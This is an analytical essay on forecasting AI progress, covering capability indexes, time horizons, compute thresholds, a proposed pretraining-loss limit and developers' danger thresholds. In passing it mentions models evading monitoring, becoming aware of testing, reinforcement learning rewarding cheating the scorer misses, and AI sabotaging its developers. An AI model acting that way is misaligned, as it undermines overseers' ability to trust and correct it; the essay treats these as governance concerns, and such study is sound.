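The four-axis index is evidence for using four axes rather than fewer. When some scores were hidden, the four-axis version gave the true values much more probability than the one-axis version did, and clearly more than the three-axis version. But the scores included people's as well as models', and people's strengths differ from the models' far more than the models' strengths differ from one another. Four axes may be needed mainly to describe people and models together.

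The Legacy QA axis is the most doubtful of the four. The most obvious thing its benchmarks share is their age. Researchers last ran the ones that define the axis most purely on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those models already scored about 90%. The axis could reflect when researchers ran these tests more than any separate ability.

ADeLe can report 18 scores for each model because each model answers thousands of questions, but that doesn't show that models vary in 18 separate ways. The published data contain 15 profiles, which can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so they couldn't reveal 18 dimensions even if they existed. The ADeLe Team replies that differences between today's models shouldn't determine which abilities to measure. Before reasoning models arrived, models differed little in reasoning, and a list of abilities based on their scores might have left out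 reasoning just before it became important. This is a good argument for measuring an ability that hardly varies yet, but it doesn't show that a long profile predicts today's results better than a short one.

Filling in more of the table with test scores would settle some of this. For example, running the old question-answering tests on current models would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out whether Legacy QA reflects a distinct ability or only when a model was released.

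## Forecasting progress from one trend or from several

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot the best score so far against time and extend the line. An index works better for this than a single benchmark, because the best models often get close to full marks on a benchmark within a year or two. But the line shows only the average pace across whatever the index covers. Separate lines for coding, mathematics and other domains can show where the pace differs, although each is noisier.

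### What single trends have shown

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the record ECI score rose between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on release with two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint, and tried 5,000 possible dates for that breakpoint. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

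The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. When the researchers refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, with breakpoints ranging from March 2023 to August 2024. They compared the two-line fit only with a single straight line, so a gradual acceleration could have produced much the same result.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested gradual curves. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model, but several smooth curves also did well. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kinds.

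The reasoning line projected a record of about 168 for 9 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and it scored 174, at the top of the interval. That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but point out that it is a single observation. Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it probably explains little of the jump.

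METR's time horizons have followed a similar path. METR had seen signs that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. With the old seven-month doubling time, it would reach only 89 hours.

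The two measures agree fairly well. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.5 to 5 ECI points, then a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

### False alarms and the choice of breakpoint

An acceleration is easier to find in four years of past data than to detect as it begins. Ho and colleagues tested a real-time detector on simulated data. In some simulations, capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast while benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the detector detected the change within two to three months. In other simulations nothing accelerated, but the detector raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long the detector had been running.

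With that many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence. Suppose the detector never misses a real doubling in the speed of progress. After an alarm, a forecaster who had put the chance of a recent doubling at 10% should raise it to about 23%, and one who started at 50% should raise it to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. On the real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also starting in April 2024, just short of their threshold of two.

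The estimated change in a trend's slope can depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company estimated the slope of its internal index, the AECI, before and after two possible breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
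| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

A later breakpoint makes the estimated speed-up larger, because the same jump is spread over a shorter period. Suppose a model scores six points above a trend of 15 points a year. If the faster period began four months before the model's release, the six extra points add 18 points a year to the slope, for a speed-up of 2.2 times. If it began two months before, they add 36, for a speed-up of 3.4 times.

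Anthropic said at the time that it did not know whether the steeper slope would last. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was on the old trend. That isn't strong evidence against a speed-up, because Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models and a trend based on the best score so far would not include it.

Half a year later, more evidence was available. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details METR's calculation, which also used the AECI. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the lower of Anthropic's two estimates, which used the earlier breakpoint and so had more data after it.

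The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the lower figure might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

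### Does capability have a y-axis?

Saying that progress is "twice as fast" only makes sense if equal steps up the vertical axis represent equal gains. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. To see why this matters, suppose hypothetically that the best model's index rises by 10 points a year and that the amount of useful work it can do doubles with every 10 points. Suppose also that each year's model takes the same benchmark, which has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

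| Year | Index | Useful output | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 150 | 4 | 88% |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 95% |

Progress is steady on the index, accelerating in output and slowing on the benchmark. All three columns list the same models in the same order. The critics accept the order but not the distances between models, which on an index depend on the assumed curve.

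Critics point to an odd consequence of treating the time horizon as an amount of capability, even though hours have a true zero and a fixed unit. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If those minutes measured capability, one routine update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The critics suspect that the exponential growth comes partly from how long people take on harder tasks. A somewhat harder task can take a person many times as long, so steady gains in a model's ability would show up as a doubling horizon.

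They also doubt that the acceleration in the ECI and the acceleration in the time horizon confirm each other. From 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests do. That could bias the index towards what the newest models are good at. METR's original suite combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress seems to speed up at about the point where the longer ones take over. The 2024 acceleration in both measures may therefore come partly from changes in the tests.

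One reply is that a time horizon has a practical meaning however it relates to "true" capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do jobs twice as long has gained an ability that people already value.

An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure these horizons are self-contained and well specified, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

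A sharp break in the trend in 2024 would be harder to dismiss as a product of the scale than a gradual acceleration, because smoothly stretching an axis can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create a sudden bend at a particular date. However, Epoch AI's data don't clearly favour a break over a smooth curve, and a change in the tests could also produce a sharp bend.

The critics' case is strongest against statements such as "models are now twice as capable" and weaker against forecasts made in the measure's own units. The prediction of an ECI score of 168 for November 2026 can be checked whether or not an ECI point is a true unit of capability. But to say what a score of 190 would mean for jobs or security, a forecaster needs evidence that links the index to those outcomes.

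### One large jump or many small gains

Averaging scores across domains can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose that in one year a model family gains 40 points in hacking and nothing in mathematics, biology or writing. Its average over the four rises by 10 points, as it would if all four had risen by 10. A forecaster who applied the average gain to each domain would underestimate the gain in hacking by 30 points and overestimate the gain in each of the others by 10.

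Averaging across domains can also reveal a change too small to detect in any single domain. Suppose 16 domains each improve by 5 points, and each measurement of change has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. In any one domain, the gain is only half a standard error, so it can't be distinguished from luck. The noise in the average is 10/√16 = 2.5 points, so the same gain stands out at two standard errors.

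This calculation assumes the errors in the 16 domains are independent. They often won't be, since a badly chosen test set-up can lower a model's scores in every domain at once. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the noise in the average is 5.9 points, and the gain shrinks to less than one standard error. Adding more domains then helps little, because the noise cannot fall below about 5.5 points.

Watching many trends separately creates another problem. Suppose nothing has changed in any of 20 domains, and a researcher tests each for an acceleration at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

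1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Ho and colleagues' detector has an average false-alarm rate of 38%. If it were applied to four independent domains, it would give at least one false alarm 85% of the time. The chance is usually lower if the domains tend to move together.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence in each test. At a significance level of 0.25% per domain, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. But the stricter level also misses more real changes. If one domain has a true jump of 2.5 standard errors, a two-sided test detects it about 70% of the time at the 5% level and about 30% of the time at the stricter one. This is a bad trade-off if the domain is dangerous and missing a jump would do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

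A forecaster can also combine the two approaches by moving each domain's estimate part of the way towards the average. How far depends on how much domains really differ and how noisy the measurements are. Suppose true gains typically vary between domains with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise is 10. The domain's own result then gets a weight of

5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

If the measured gain in hacking is 40 points and the average gain across domains is 10, the best estimate for hacking is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 points. Sixteen independent measurements of hacking would cut the noise to 2.5 and raise the weight to 0.8. If they still showed a gain of 40, the estimate would be 34. A surprising jump in one domain is therefore a good reason to test that domain much more. However, the formula assumes that extreme gains are rare, and outsiders have good reason to drop that assumption when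 a developer has just trained a model specifically for hacking.

### Do domains advance at different rates?

AI progress probably follows different trends in different domains, though the evidence covers few of them. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI examined the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index of WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. Progress had sped up on the first three, where reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

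Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's rules may explain the difference. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The result would also fit the critics' explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark and didn't add new kinds of test in 2024. But the analysis had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

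The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Those subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR has started to test models on hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a lower level of ability, but they don't show whether models are improving more slowly at these tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are getting better at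 hard-to-score tasks too, but a doubling time is difficult to estimate for work that nobody can score precisely.

Even within software, a model's time horizon doesn't show how much its success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

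People use the software trend to forecast AI progress well beyond software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The article adds that many of those who share the graph take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

None of these studies compares a pooled forecast with separate domain forecasts over the same period, and the closest evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues' index predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, but this was a comparison among existing models rather than a forecast. For WeirdML, extending the benchmark's own trend would have produced a better forecast than expecting progress to accelerate because the ECI had.

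Ho and colleagues say that when a single capability number works badly for a benchmark, extrapolating that benchmark's own scores may be better. Extending their pooled trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Separate trends for each domain might also have missed the change, since there was no sign in the earlier scores of a new way of training models.

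It may be reasonable to start by assuming that domains improve at the same rate from different levels. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a domain's horizon is a hundredth of the one for software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach today's software level. That takes about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven months.

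## Limits set on a single number: training compute and pretraining loss

Governments and AI developers also use single numbers to decide which models need safeguards. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. US state laws such as California's SB 53 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers who cross either threshold take on extra duties, such as testing or reporting, but can still train and release the model. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that would stop developers, based on how well a model predicts text.

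### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists the advantages of basing thresholds on training compute. Training an advanced model requires a lot of compute. Compute is also a simple quantity that a developer can estimate before training and an inspector can check afterwards. And because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a threshold exempts universities and small companies.

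Training compute also tracks performance, but only partly. A model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers use more operations to train it, but particular skills improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^22 operations could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around that amount.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. On this view the threshold is only a filter, and what happens next depends on evaluations of the models it catches. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that relied on a compute threshold, and his veto message asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called thresholds the best tool for limiting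 the regulatory burden, since most developers never come near them.

That seems right to me, but it's worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. Catching a harmless model means some unnecessary paperwork for the developer, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody carries out the evaluations that were supposed to follow.

### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

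Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Ho and colleagues later estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how quickly each rate would erode a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| | Doubling every nine months | Sixfold a year |
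|---|---|---|
| Gain in one year | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Operations needed two years later to match a 10^26 model | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time until a 10^25 model can match it | 30 months | 15 months |

If lawmakers lowered the threshold sixfold every year to keep up, it would soon cover small developers, and sparing them was one of the reasons for choosing compute.

Even a threshold that kept pace with efficiency would still count all operations equally, although some add far more ability than others. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute Based AI Policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Spending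 the same compute on more pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

Training compute totals leave out some of the compute that matters. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and current rules typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. Giving a model a web browser or a coding environment also makes it more capable without further training.

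A large training run can also yield surprisingly little improvement. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of ability than compute is. A better algorithm can lower the loss even if the training run uses the same compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason.

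In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

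loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on for all N tokens. This average is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. The perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Most of the loss comes from the token with the lowest probability. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.001, the loss would have been 2.57.

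OpenAI uses a fixed test set of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main values from Pachocki's essay. The last two columns are derived from these values.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
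| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

### Compression as the source of ability

Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. A token takes fewer bits to store when a model assigns it a higher probability, so a model with a loss of 0.76 could compress OpenAI's test code into about 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

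Pachocki argues that general ability comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. In Pachocki's view, the diverse techniques of AI development mostly harness an intelligence that this much simpler process has already produced, even though from a distance each technique seems aimed at a particular skill. The idea is plausible because text contains the results of many kinds of thinking. Working out what a function returns helps to predict the line of code after the call, and following a proof helps to predict its next step.

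This is an unusually direct form of the causal claim about a single scale. The ECI infers a general capability from its effects, which are benchmark scores. If Pachocki is right, loss measures something much closer to the cause, and nobody has to choose benchmarks or how to weight them, though someone still has to choose the test text.

The proposal follows from that claim. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross the first one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects current auditing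 methods to get worse as loss falls, and expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay doesn't give a value for the first limit or a start date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed the proposal.

Pachocki admits four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

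- Losses are hard to compare across developers.
- A loss value is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on.
- Loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Because a limit on pretraining loss isn't tied to evaluations, evaluators couldn't use a limit of 0.70 to decide what to test for. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

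Some of any text is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss has a floor above zero. Because that floor is unknown, it is hard to say how large an improvement a given drop in loss is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same drop would remove less than a quarter.

### Seven times faster

OpenAI has published pretraining loss values for 13 models. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these values and found a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

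Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration very striking and discuss what further data would help to interpret it. But the steep line covers only about nine months, and the choice of breakpoint can matter a lot over so short a period, as it did for Anthropic's index. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog doubts that it is an artefact but considers it possible.

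Ord has also objected that the test uses code, which could overstate recent models' abilities because developers now train them more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which is some evidence against Ord's objection, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code.

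Loss has a true zero and a fixed unit, so the sevenfold figure is meaningful as a measure of prediction. But even if it is exactly right, it doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. The earlier rate was low partly because OpenAI was making progress in other ways. The loss of its models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model. Yet the public ECI rose by about 25 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Comparing 2026 with a period when most of the progress didn't show up in loss is bound to make the acceleration look large.

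### Developers who count different tokens

Losses are harder to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. That gap comes only from tokenization, but it is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced the mathematical results.

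So a naive common limit would stop Anthropic well before OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees quickly answered that the essay wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since testers can divide the total by the number of characters instead. Manheim objects that people who want a common rule in good faith should themselves explain why it has to be changed to be fair.

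Changes in tokenizer can also distort comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss would have risen from 0.91 to 0.96 without any change in the model's ability. The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 could then be hiding some progress.

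The companies also test on different text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, because each developer measures on its own code. But even the slopes depend on the tokenizer. If one developer's tokenizer splits the same text into 30% more tokens, its loss will fall more slowly for the same improvement. A ratio of two slopes from one company, such as METR's factor of seven, doesn't have this problem as long as the tokenizer stays the same.

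Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the leading developers. I agree that this is one of the smaller obstacles.

### A limit that stops the weaker model

A much bigger limit is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains made afterward, when developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at reasoning, writing code and acting as an agent. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. These are the figures oaoage reports for four OpenAI models.

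| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 AECI points apart with almost the same loss. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has an AECI of 137, but allowed o3, which has an AECI of 149. The differences are smaller among Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses and AECI values of 130, 133 and 140.

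A defender of the limit could say that it restricts the raw material for later training. GPT-4.5 didn't get the reasoning training that o3 got, and might well have overtaken o3 if it had. On this view, GPT-4.5's lower loss was a sign of what OpenAI could have built from it. This is a good reply if pretraining quality soon becomes the bottleneck for everything else, but the record so far suggests that can take years. A limit of 0.89 agreed in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

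Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow things down. The data were 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with base models tested in a way that doesn't depend on their tokenizers. A straight-line formula predicted each model's ECI from its loss and its release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The term c, the gain per year among models with equal loss, came to 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, they would gain about 14 points in two years under a cap, compared with 27 without one.

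Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace, but isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. The sample also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move money and researchers into work the cap didn't cover, which could make the remaining progress faster than 6.9 points a year.

Kaplan expects developers who can't lower loss to scale up reinforcement learning instead. In a reply quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason for concern is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating that the scorer doesn't notice. A cap on loss would therefore push developers from pretraining towards a part of training that may be harder to keep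 safe.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap.

### Gaming the limit and storing up progress

A limit on loss also gives developers a reason to make their loss look higher than it is. Normally they want their test results to look good, and the worry is that they will train on the test.

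A developer can easily use crude methods to raise a model's loss while keeping it capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also add a dummy token, train the model to give it half of the probability every time, and delete it when people use the model. Each real token would have half its former probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model's loss would rise from 0.76 to 1.45, far above GPT-3.5's, without the model losing any ability.

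An auditor would catch tricks like these quickly. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it's unclear what counts as gaming. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or add data that happens to raise the loss. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game, while Manheim thought it harder to game than most other measures unless a company deliberately sabotaged it. Both could be right, since how easy it is to game depends on whether anyone is checking.

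Stein-Perlman's other objection is that a limit on trained models lets better algorithms pile up unused. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, because someone could steal the algorithms, or a company could leave the agreement and quickly jump most of the way back to the old trend. But they point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. For instance, limits on compute leave idle chips that a company can switch back to research. Unused progress makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

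They conclude that the limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They would support it as it stands if a reasonable third party enforced it, and they would like it much more if it also restricted work on pretraining algorithms. Pachocki's essay doesn't say who would enforce the limit.

Another option is to limit how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable. That is also a single number, but somebody has to decide which work counts toward it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would count all of a company's work. That definition would be nearly impossible to evade, but it would give the company no reason to prefer safety research. Their own definition excludes some work and errs on the side of counting too much.

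### Several measures or one

Kaplan would rather use several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and other developers, and Kaplan also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The measures form a short profile, and only the first is a capability index.

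Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more figures, which describe the company rather than any one model: how much of its AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee what AI agents do on its systems, and how it divides its compute. These figures could reveal a build-up of research that limits on individual models would miss. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that the evaluators can monitor such figures.

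The problem with a set of measures like this is that people can dispute every part of it. METR's assessment of Anthropic probably shows what to expect. METR had unusually good access but still reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Competitors can also learn something from a loss value, as Pachocki acknowledges, but it is one figure, and OpenAI was willing to publish it.

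Training compute and pretraining loss are also available early. A developer can estimate compute before training and read off the loss during pretraining. It can measure the AECI or a model's ability to evade monitoring only once the model is trained, and by then the model could already be stolen or misused. A fixed number is also hard to dispute. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a concrete measurement, though they would still want competent auditors to check it.

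I think these advantages are real and are the best argument for including loss in an agreement. But it would still be unsafe to leave out the other measures, because a limit that allows o3 and stops GPT-4.5 precisely measures the wrong thing. Pachocki seems to accept this, since the proposal also refers to "other measurements". The disagreement with Kaplan is therefore smaller than the headlines suggest, and is mostly about which number should come first.

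Any agreement with more than one measure needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an AECI of 140. If a developer has to stop when a model crosses either limit, the rule halts o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 and allows only GPT-4o. If the developer has to stop only when a model crosses both, the rule allows all four. The stricter rule will sometimes halt a model that turns out to be harmless, but it doesn't let a good result on one measure cancel a bad result on the other.

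## Danger thresholds set domain by domain

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework that sets a separate threshold for each kind of danger. A model may cross the threshold for hacking while staying far below the one for biological weapons, in which case the developer adds safeguards only against hacking.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers usually begin by working with experts to describe a threat, such as a small group without specialist training making a biological weapon. They then name the capability that would make the threat much more likely to succeed, and test whether a model has it. If it does, or if the tests can't rule it out, they add safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

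Some tests take much more effort than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the simplest approach is to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model does worse across the board than one already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that it is safe too. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a bottleneck skill, one that experts think most people lack, such as practical laboratory work. If the model can't supply that skill, the bottleneck remains. The most direct test is a simulation, in which novices attempt a stand-in for the core of the threat with and without the model, and the developer compares their success rates.

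The comparison with an older model relies partly on general ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers don't have to test every dangerous domain exhaustively. It also warns that two models can score the same on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow domain that matters.

### Different companies, different lists

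OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but the table takes its domains from a summary of version 3, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*.

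| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that works against its developers or users | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Yes |

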